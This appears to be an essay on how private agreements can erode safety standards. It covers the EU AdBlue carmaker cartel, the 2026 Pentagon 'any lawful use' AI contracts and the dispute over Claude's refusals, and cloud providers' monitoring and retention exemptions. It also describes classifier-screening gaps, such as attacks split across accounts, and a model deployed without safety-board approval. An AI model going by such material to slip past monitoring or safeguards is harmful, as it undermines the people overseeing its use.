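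The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), the Polish edition of its summary of the decision, reports that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen agreed at a meeting on 25 June 2009 to use small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres. They assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 kilometres, which for most manufacturers meant a tank of 8 to 10 litres. A car that used 2 litres per 1,000 kilometres would have emptied a 10-litre tank after 5,000 kilometres. By agreeing on both the tank and the range, the companies came close to agreeing on how much cleaning their cars would do.

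The carmakers knew that using more AdBlue could, in some real driving conditions, clean the exhaust beyond what the rules required. They also signalled to each other that they would not try to exceed the standards. In 2011 they confirmed that they wanted to move to smaller tanks. By the Commission's count, the coordination lasted 1,925 days. It ended on 1 October 2014, when they concluded at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform tank size.

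The Commission fined the Volkswagen group €502.4 million and BMW €372.8 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the contacts in December 2015. The Commission cut Volkswagen's fine by 45% for cooperating with the investigation, and gave Volkswagen and BMW 10% off each for settling. It reduced the fines by a further 20% because it had never punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development. Before these reductions, its formula set each company's fine at roughly the value of its 2013 sales of new diesel cars with the technology.

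### Why meeting the legal minimum was not enough

Any of these companies could lawfully have decided on its own to meet the emission limit and go no further, but it would have had to worry that a rival would sell a cleaner car. By agreeing, the companies "removed the uncertainty about their future market conduct" on cleaning emissions beyond the legal requirements, according to the Commission, as quoted by DieselNet.

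A legal minimum normally leaves companies free to compete by exceeding it. Some buyers may pay for a cleaner car, and regulators can see from such a car that a stricter limit is practical. Companies that agree not to exceed the minimum make it the maximum too, even if they obey every emission rule. According to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the German carmakers had technology that could cut emissions "beyond what was legally required".

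The Commission treated the agreement as restricting competition by its purpose, so it did not have to prove that the companies had fitted smaller tanks to their cars. It acknowledged that the companies never adopted a uniform tank size and that the tanks they fitted were much larger than those they had discussed.

The Commission's competition department saw no reason to pursue much of their cooperation, and its letter *Case AT.40178* (2021) listed eight such activities. For example, the companies had standardised the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, so every car could use the same bottles and pumps. They had also set joint minimum requirements for some parts, but each company remained free to demand more. The department also accepted their common position on future emission laws, as long as they used it only to influence legislation and not to coordinate what they sold.

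The Commission's original accusations were broader than its final decision, which covers only coordination on diesel cleaning from 2009. In 2019 it alleged that this coordination began in 2006 and that the companies had also colluded over particle filters for petrol cars, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*.

### Did the German agreement make cars dirtier?

BMW argues that the agreement did not make its cars dirtier. According to BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, the company consistently fitted tanks much larger than those discussed, put two of them in most vehicles, and added a second system for removing NOx. This is BMW's account of its own conduct, but it fits the Commission's remark about the larger tanks.

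*Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion about the agreement. It combined data on European car sales, tank sizes and road emissions from 2007 to 2018 with an economic model of the market. Diesel cars emitted on average three times as much NOx as the standard allowed, and more than 70% failed to comply. The average AdBlue tank held 16 litres, about 13 litres less than the estimated size needed for compliance. Even a tank much larger than the 8 to 10 litres the carmakers discussed could therefore have been too small.

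It is less certain what would have happened without the agreement. In one of their scenarios, the whole industry would have complied, so the agreement between three companies pulled everyone below the standard. In another, the industry would have fallen short anyway, and the agreement only made those three companies' cars worse. The estimated cost to society, after counting the gains to carmakers and buyers, ranges from €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion. The economists say the cartel's fine was large enough to cover the damage, but they put the fine at €2.7 billion. Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021) confirms that the Commission imposed a total of €875 million, which is less than even the lowest estimate of the damage.

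Companies may expect a lower penalty when they abandon a standard together. The study also estimates that coordination reduced the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million, depending on the scenario. This is partly because being caught together would spread 22% to 43% of the damage to their reputations. A company that is breaking the rules is also less likely to report a rival, and a small tank looks less suspicious when competitors have small tanks too.

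### The four-part test

| Part of the test | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| A common standard existed | Probably not for much of the period | Yes, the EU emission limits |
| The companies made a private agreement bearing on it | The licence is on record; nobody proved an agreement to delay | Yes |
| Practice fell below the standard | Not established | Yes, according to the economists |
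| The agreement caused the fall | Not established | Disputed |

The American case fails the test because there was presumably no law requiring the device when the alleged conspiracy began. The plaintiffs claimed the companies feared that a working device would lead to such a law, which suggests that none existed yet. California and federal emission standards existed by early 1968, but most of the alleged delay came earlier. If the allegations were true, the companies kept a standard from developing. That could harm the public as much as weakening an existing standard, but it would not involve breaking a promise.

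The German case comes closer to meeting the test. It clearly meets the first two parts, and the economists' emissions data suggest that it meets the third. The Commission's case, however, was about cleaning emissions beyond what the standard required. On that basis the third part fails, because a company that does only the minimum still meets the standard. The test can therefore miss an agreement that removes the safety margin above a standard if the companies still comply with it. Either way, the agreement's effect is uncertain. The emissions data include cars from companies outside the agreement, so some of the shortfall may have come from companies acting alone or copying one another.

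### What an AI counterpart would look like

An AI version of the German agreement might concern the classifiers that screen a model's incoming requests for attempts to get help with biological weapons. Stricter screening refuses more harmless requests and can slow down replies. Customers notice both, but few notice the reduction in risk, just as car buyers notice boot space more than NOx. Suppose several developers have promised to use a classifier that blocks 90% of test attacks, and two of them could reach 97%. If those two agreed not to go above 90%, they would still keep their promises, but customers and regulators would not see that 97% was achievable.

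An AI counterpart to the American allegations would look more like responsible cooperation. Developers might pool their methods for detecting dangerous behaviour in models, which is close to what companies promised the White House in 2023. Warning signs would be a term that stopped any member from publishing or using a method until all the others consented, or a promise to comment on proposed safety rules only through a trade association. Trade associations can be involved in such arrangements. In 2025 the European Commission fined the carmakers' association ACEA €500,000 for organising meetings and contacts in a separate cartel over vehicle recycling, as Euronews (2025) reported.

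No agreement of either kind between AI developers appears to be on the public record, but the car cases suggest that one could stay hidden for years. Daimler reported the German agreement almost six and a half years after the 2009 meeting, and the Justice Department sued the American carmakers about sixteen years after the conspiracy allegedly began. Both periods are longer than the time since the Seoul commitments, which were made less than two and a half years ago.

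## Contracts with one powerful customer: the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms

Since January 2026 the US Department of Defense has wanted every contract for AI services to contain an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the vendor's usage policy forbids it. Anthropic refused, and the resulting dispute made these contracts better known than most deals between a developer and a customer. The department also calls itself the Department of War, the name used in many of the documents.

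### From pilot contracts to a required clause

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Dawn reported. OpenAI had announced its award in June, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The companies agreed to build prototypes for work ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. The outlet obtained them through a lawsuit.

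Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the government accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions when it awarded the contract. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi writes that the contract had no clause allowing all lawful use, and that such explicit language is unusual in defence contracts.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo that required "any lawful use" language in all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads this instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. A model trained to refuse certain requests can block a lawful use just as a contract can.

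By then, or soon afterwards, Anthropic's rivals had accepted the term for unclassified work. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that Google and xAI also removed some of their models' restrictions, while OpenAI supplied ChatGPT with its standard guardrails. But Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that all three had lifted their ordinary safeguards. A source told Axios that the term hardly matters for unclassified work, where people mostly want help with tasks like making PowerPoint slides. It matters much more on classified networks, where Anthropic's Claude was the only model available. A source said that xAI had accepted the term there too.

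Anthropic asked for two exceptions: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision. According to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights.

### The break and the agreements that followed

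On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. The government can use this label to stop its contractors from using a company's products, and had previously applied it to vendors linked to foreign adversaries, such as Huawei. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and the department notified Anthropic the next day.

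OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later acknowledged that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March Altman published amendments on surveillance. Sources cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) said the parties had not formally signed the revised agreement by the next day.

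Google reached a classified agreement in late April, accepting "all lawful use". On 1 May the department announced agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection AI. Together with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, the new owner of xAI, that made seven companies. All seven agreements allow "lawful operational use", according to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms*. Harris and Cho count eight companies as of that date. Officials said they wanted to avoid depending on "any one single company or set of limitations".

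The Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government on the first designation, which relied on a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. She called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the government wanted to make a public example of the company.

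On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld by two votes to one the second designation, which relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that Hegseth's judgment only had to be reasonable and that the law did not require malice on Anthropic's part, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The majority accepted as reasonable the department's fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

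According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also relied on Anthropic's ability, at least in theory, to influence the model through updates. The government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version once it was in use.

The courts could reach different results on the statutes because the first law requires a bad motive and the second, in the majority's view, does not. The dissenting judge thought both laws require one. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech because Lin accepted Anthropic's First Amendment claim and the D.C. Circuit rejected it.

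According to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and there appears to be no public record of a later ruling or settlement.

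### How the terms differ

None of these contracts is public in full. OpenAI published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and Axios quoted the amendments in *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). Google's terms come from press reports, including Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Anthropic's column shows what the company reportedly wanted in a new agreement.

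| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "All lawful use" |
| Domestic surveillance | Explicit ban on mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | Stated commitment against mass surveillance, which critics call non-binding |
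| Autonomous weapons | Explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons | Ban where law or policy requires human control | Stated commitment to "appropriate human oversight", which critics call non-binding |
| Safety settings | Not disclosed | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| Who first decides whether a use is allowed | Anthropic | The government | The government |

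OpenAI's original surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left open how much monitoring would count as constrained. The amended version says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". This wording is stronger but still has two important qualifications.

One ambiguity is the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which comes before the ban. It might mean that the law supports the ban, or that the contract bans only what the law already bans. Suppose an agency buys phone location data from a broker and asks the model to identify people who attended a protest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the government can legally buy commercial datasets and analyse them with AI. If he is right, the contract forbids this use on the first reading but may allow it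 on the second.

Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement favours the second reading, because the Pentagon itself interprets the laws and policies that define the limits. But one argument for OpenAI's side is that the amendment's ban covers tracking Americans through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". If buying such data is lawful, a ban on only unlawful surveillance would make those words pointless, and courts usually try to give every term in a contract some effect.

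The other qualification is "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign group's contacts, and the answer includes private details about Americans who wrote to its members. The analyst did not set out to monitor Americans, so the department could say it had kept to the contract. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results, or has procedures for handling them.

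The weapons clause has a similar gap. Its ban on the system independently directing autonomous weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no other rule requires human control, the clause forbids nothing. The department's main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each use of force, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*.

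The directive is also internal policy, which the department can rewrite without Congress. OpenAI says a rewrite would not matter, because the contract refers to the laws and policies that exist today. The published extract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, and names several other rules, including the Fourth Amendment and the National Security Act of 1947. But it also relies on "applicable" laws and directives that it neither names nor dates. Judging how well the contract fixes today's rules in place would require the rest of the text.

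### Enforcing the limits

Under an ordinary federal contract, a contractor that thinks the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working and seek money later. Much of the reporting suggests these deals are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal procurement rules. If so, a developer has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but by then the government would already have used the model in a way the contract forbids.

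A company may be unable to end its contract in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic withdrew it before a replacement was ready.

Explicit bans have some of the same weaknesses. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that it makes little sense to distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts but expect Anthropic's restrictions to hold. She has a point, since a government prepared to ignore one clause might ignore another. But a flat ban on mass domestic surveillance would leave less room for dispute than a ban that depends on what existing law allows.

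A developer can enforce either kind of ban only if it knows what the customer is doing. According to The Intercept, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Using the tools in that strike would not necessarily have breached either of Anthropic's limits, but his answer raises doubts about whether the company could detect a breach. Axios' sources disagreed about how much of the Pentagon's operations Anthropic could see.

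OpenAI therefore relies heavily on technical safeguards, which can prevent a forbidden use instead of punishing it afterwards. It runs the models on cloud servers, not on weapons or other devices in the field. It controls the classifiers that screen requests, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances monitor how the system works. The company says this arrangement lets it independently check whether the government has crossed OpenAI's limits, and that it will not supply models with the guardrails turned off.

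These safeguards are probably better at stopping some uses than others. A classifier can block an obvious request to build files on American protesters, but it may have more trouble with a request to sort a list of names that doesn't show where the names came from. Keeping the model in the cloud prevents a drone from carrying a copy, but a drone with a network connection could still receive targeting decisions from a server, as The Decoder noted.

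If a safeguard blocks a lawful use, each side could claim that the contract supports it, because the contract allows all lawful purposes and OpenAI says it controls the safeguards. Altman told employees that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests the safeguards depend partly on the government's continued goodwill.

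The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that statement and later said the document was not final. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its entire text.

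The draft is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but poor evidence of what OpenAI accepted. If OpenAI's account is right, a supplier could refuse one of the Pentagon's demands and keep the contract.

### Were the limits ever a common standard?

OpenAI says that several other frontier developers generally share its limits, and a Google spokesperson referred to a "private and public sector consensus". If these limits were a common standard, contracts that replaced them with "any lawful use" terms could have weakened that standard.

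The limits look more like similar company policies than a common standard. Neither the White House promises of 2023 nor the Seoul commitments ban mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The companies' own limits also differ. Google opposes autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", which would allow some weapons that a ban on all fully autonomous weapons would prohibit. OpenAI adds a limit on high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses at every classification level.

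OpenAI and Google had already dropped some of their limits before Hegseth's memo, so it cannot have caused those changes. OpenAI's terms explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google abandoned its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025. The available evidence suggests that each company acted unilaterally, although the prospect of military contracts may have encouraged them.

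The first part of the four-part test is therefore probably not met. The second part is clearly met, because each supplier negotiated terms with the government that bear on these limits. The third part, whether practice weakened, is very hard to judge without access to classified networks. The military has used Claude to help identify targets in Iran, but that does not show that any model, including a newer supplier's, has chosen and attacked targets without human control.

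On the fourth part, there is good evidence that the government caused the change in contract language. Hegseth required a particular term, and contracts containing it followed. This does not show that the new language changed how the military used the models, or that the military would have behaved differently under explicit bans.

Refusals may connect these contracts more strongly to the common standards, because safety frameworks rely partly on models refusing dangerous requests. The D.C. Circuit treated Claude's refusals as evidence of a security risk. Seventeen former national security officials arguing for a rehearing predicted to the court that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Google's agreement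 to adjust its safety settings could have a similar effect if it extends to safeguards in the company's framework, but no public evidence shows that it does.

### Did the rivals weaken Anthropic's position?

Anthropic had considerable leverage in early 2026 because the Pentagon had no other frontier model ready on its classified networks. A senior official told Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Each rival willing to accept the Pentagon's terms weakened Anthropic's leverage.

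The Decoder argued that OpenAI undercut Anthropic, and that the Pentagon would have had far fewer options if the leading developers had refused together. That seems right about bargaining power, but the timing limits OpenAI's responsibility. Hegseth announced the designation before OpenAI announced its deal, so OpenAI's announcement could not have prompted his decision. However, OpenAI and the department had been negotiating for a few days, and those talks may have made him more confident.

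The new suppliers could not replace Claude immediately. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. A joint refusal might therefore have worked for some months, if xAI's model was not good enough to replace Claude.

Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. In the earlier three-supplier example, a company with enough other business could afford to refuse, and Anthropic seems to have been in that position. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to about $900 billion by early May, according to The Next Web. It went public in November at almost $2 trillion, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

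The department's move away from Claude still meant that explicit bans on certain uses covered less of the AI on classified networks, even though no supplier had to weaken its own policy. The government replaced a model whose developer insisted on those bans with models from developers that accepted broader terms.

### Pressure from the customer and choices by the suppliers

The government put heavy pressure on all the suppliers. An official told Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three companies. Lin also found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. After 27 February, every supplier knew that it could lose more than one contract if it refused. Rosen notes that the department could have terminated Anthropic's contract or reopened it to competition. Either would have let the department find a more willing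 supplier without telling its other contractors to avoid Anthropic.

But the differences between the suppliers' terms suggest that they still had choices. xAI accepted the "any lawful use" term before the government carried out its threat against Anthropic. Google reportedly agreed to change its safety settings on request, while OpenAI says it kept control of its own. Pressure may explain why all three accepted lawful-use language, but not why Google apparently conceded more than OpenAI.

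Competition between the suppliers probably added to the pressure to accept the Pentagon's terms. Altman told employees that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". A developer that expects a rival to accept has less reason to refuse, even if the two never speak. There is no public evidence that the suppliers agreed among themselves to accept the terms.

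In OpenAI's defense, it asked the government to offer every developer the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. It also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Equal terms would have made it harder for the Pentagon to use one supplier's concessions to pressure another, but they would also have spread the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic objected to. Google's reported terms suggest that not all later suppliers got, or insisted on, the control that OpenAI says it kept.

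### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is that the military, which answers to elected leaders, should decide how to use its tools. Officials told Axios that they could not debate individual uses with Anthropic before or after an operation. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If he is right, the dispute covered much more than the two exceptions Anthropic emphasised, and the department had good reason to look for another supplier.

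Some people who worry about military AI also dislike letting companies decide how it is used. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions about warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility. A company can drop its limits when its management changes or it needs the money, and voters cannot remove its executives.

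But the argument for democratic control does not necessarily favour "any lawful use" terms. It is strongest when elected representatives have made the relevant rules, and in late April Axios reported that Congress was far from passing any on military AI. Until Congress does, the broad term leaves many decisions to the department that wants to use the model. Tillipman calls the current approach "regulation by contract" and argues that it lacks the public debate and durability of a statute. Each contract binds only its signatories, and the next one may contain different limits.

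Rosen also points out that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals, which has long concerned America's allies. Foreign nationals do not vote in American elections and had no part in the negotiations.

### The attempt to extend the terms to civilian agencies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, proposed similar terms for civilian contracts. Its draft would have required vendors to allow "any lawful" government purpose and prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's discretionary policies. A company could therefore have had to remove safeguards for civilian agencies as well as for the military.

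GSA revised the draft in June after industry criticism and issued a final clause on 28 September. The clause applies only when the government buys a system in which a language model is a "material feature", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). It requires vendors to make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. It also lets the government test a model for bias and safety and suspend its use at any time, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reported.

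The March draft is evidence that GSA considered extending the Pentagon's approach to civilian suppliers, but not that those suppliers must now accept it. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the final clause took effect on 19 October as a departure from GSA's existing regulations, and formal rulemaking with public comment will follow. Companies and the public had two chances to comment on drafts of the clause, whereas the Pentagon and its suppliers negotiated their terms in private.

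## Exemptions in contracts with partners and business customers

Many businesses use frontier models through a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. The contract between the developer and the provider determines which of them monitors for misuse, and a separate agreement with the customer may exempt both from doing so. Amazon and Microsoft have accepted the same voluntary pledges as the leading developers, but the pledges do not specify which company must monitor a model that one built and another sells.

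### One model, from developer to customer

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos models. Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking parts. For example, an attacker might use one account to map a company's network, another to write a login script and a third to disguise the traffic. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it can detect such misuse only by storing data long enough to connect the parts. It therefore stopped offering zero data retention, under which the seller keeps no prompts or answers, as a standard option for Fable 5 and required this data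 to be kept for 30 days.

This was a large change for customers of Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to many developers' models. According to the early June version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS looked for misuse automatically, stored no prompts or answers, and gave model developers at most some statistics from its classifiers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that, to use Fable 5, customers had to agree that AWS could send their data to Anthropic for human review. At this point, Anthropic's terms with AWS had made monitoring stricter.

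AWS has since taken over the reviewing. It describes the new arrangement in AWS's *Data retention* and in the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*:

| | Filters | Monitoring | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supplies classifiers that block some cyber and biology requests | Does not receive prompts or answers | Decides which customers may have zero retention |
| AWS | Runs its own abuse detection | Keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what classifiers flag | Applies the exemptions, and can suspend a customer |
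| Customer | Cannot remove Anthropic's classifiers by changing its retention settings | Will receive the alerts itself under a planned system | Can ask for zero retention |

AWS and Anthropic give accounts of review and retention that do not quite match. AWS says its staff may review flagged traffic, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states that Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety flags. Anthropic may mean review by its own staff. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also requires data to be retained for at least 30 days on every platform, while AWS gives 30 days as the maximum. The contract between the companies, which is not public, presumably settles both points.

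### Customers who may keep nothing

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the retention rule hard to accept. A law firm, for example, may have no right to let a software company read its clients' files. After working with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under this system, the customer stores the data in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated tools search it for signs of misuse. The alerts go to the customer, and Anthropic does not require review by its own staff.

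That should work well against a thief who has stolen an employee's password, because the customer is the victim and wants to stop the attack. It is much weaker if the customer is misusing the model, or if the culprit works on the team that reads the alerts. Requests that an attacker has spread across several companies' accounts may also be harder to connect when each company holds its own records.

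The new system was still not generally available in November 2026. Until it is, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their own internal work. On Bedrock, they can do so until 31 December. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply to them, but by Anthropic's own reasoning their safeguards are weaker for now, because nobody keeps the records that the company considers necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.

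Customers' objections clearly influenced the change, and competition may have too. On 19 August OpenAI previewed a similar system that would send it a narrow safety signal without exposing the customer's prompts, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). An Anthropic employee confirmed his company's plans the next day, The Stack reported. Anthropic was already working with its customers by then, so it did not design its system in response to OpenAI's announcement, but it could have expected to lose banks and hospitals to any rival with easier terms.

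### Microsoft's power to switch safeguards off

Microsoft offers broader exemptions for the models it sells through Azure. Every customer can adjust how serious harmful content must be before the filters block it. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off or to change abuse monitoring. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an "eligible program" can apply, and they must meet additional requirements. Some advanced models have stricter rules for turning monitoring off.

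The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* explained that exemptions from monitoring were for uses with a low likelihood of harmful output or misuse. Applicants had to attest to specific uses. If Microsoft agreed to switch monitoring off, it stored none of the customer's prompts or answers. A hospital that summarises patient records could make a good case for an exemption. But if it later used the same account for something else, Microsoft would have no stored prompts to reveal the change. Microsoft acknowledges that it may detect abuse less accurately when people do not review flagged content.

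Having an account team is also an odd qualification for a safety exemption, because companies usually assign account teams to customers who spend a lot, and spending a lot does not make a customer's use of a model safe. Microsoft presumably does know these customers better than it knows others, and it can hold them to a contract.

The terms for the same developer's models can also differ between sellers. On Bedrock, AWS keeps traffic from OpenAI's proprietary models only if a classifier flags it, and eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing. A customer that cannot get an exemption from one cloud provider may be able to get one from another. Anthropic tries to prevent this by applying its retention rule to its most capable models wherever they are sold and deciding on exemptions itself.

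### The Deployment Safety Board and the India test

Microsoft also puts OpenAI's models in its own products. In 2021 the two companies established the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. A model that reached one of their jointly defined capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or before a partner used it. Microsoft described the board to the UK government in 2023 and listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed.

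The board did not approve every use of GPT-4 in advance. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said that the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

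Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this, saying the test had not used any OpenAI model, according to the article's original version in the NZ Herald. After publication, Microsoft confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations, according to the updated article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024). Shaw now said that Bing "did run a small flight", meaning a limited trial.

Microsoft's reversal leaves little doubt that it ran the test without the board's prior approval. The evidence about the board's inaction is weaker because it comes mainly from Kokotajlo, who was repeating what others had told him. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test. If so, OpenAI objected but could not or did not stop its partner.

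The India test does not meet the four-part test for erosion by agreement. It took place before the White House promises of July 2023, so Microsoft had not yet accepted a common standard. In this case the private agreement was itself the safeguard, and it failed because Microsoft did not follow it. The public found out more than a year later, and only because a former employee spoke to a newspaper.

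### Safety terms in the partnership contracts

A disputed clause from 2019 comes closer to weakening a safety promise. OpenAI's charter included a "merge and assist" promise. If another developer came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made keeping this promise his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in the company. According to Tech Brew's account of his notes, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger.

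If Amodei's notes are accurate, a contract gave Microsoft, an investor, the power to stop OpenAI from keeping a public promise, while the charter's wording stayed the same. But the promise was OpenAI's alone, not a common standard, and there is no sign that Microsoft ever used the veto. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic, so his account needs support beyond his own notes.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced revised partnership terms under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. The panel adds an outside check on that claim, which has large commercial consequences, but not on whether a particular model is safe to release. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would also extend to models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define.

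### Less restricted models for security teams

People who defend computer systems often need to do what attackers do. For example, a tester may have to write code that exploits a flaw to find out whether it is serious. A filter that blocks this code for everyone also blocks the people trying to fix the flaw, which is the main argument for giving some users a less restricted model.

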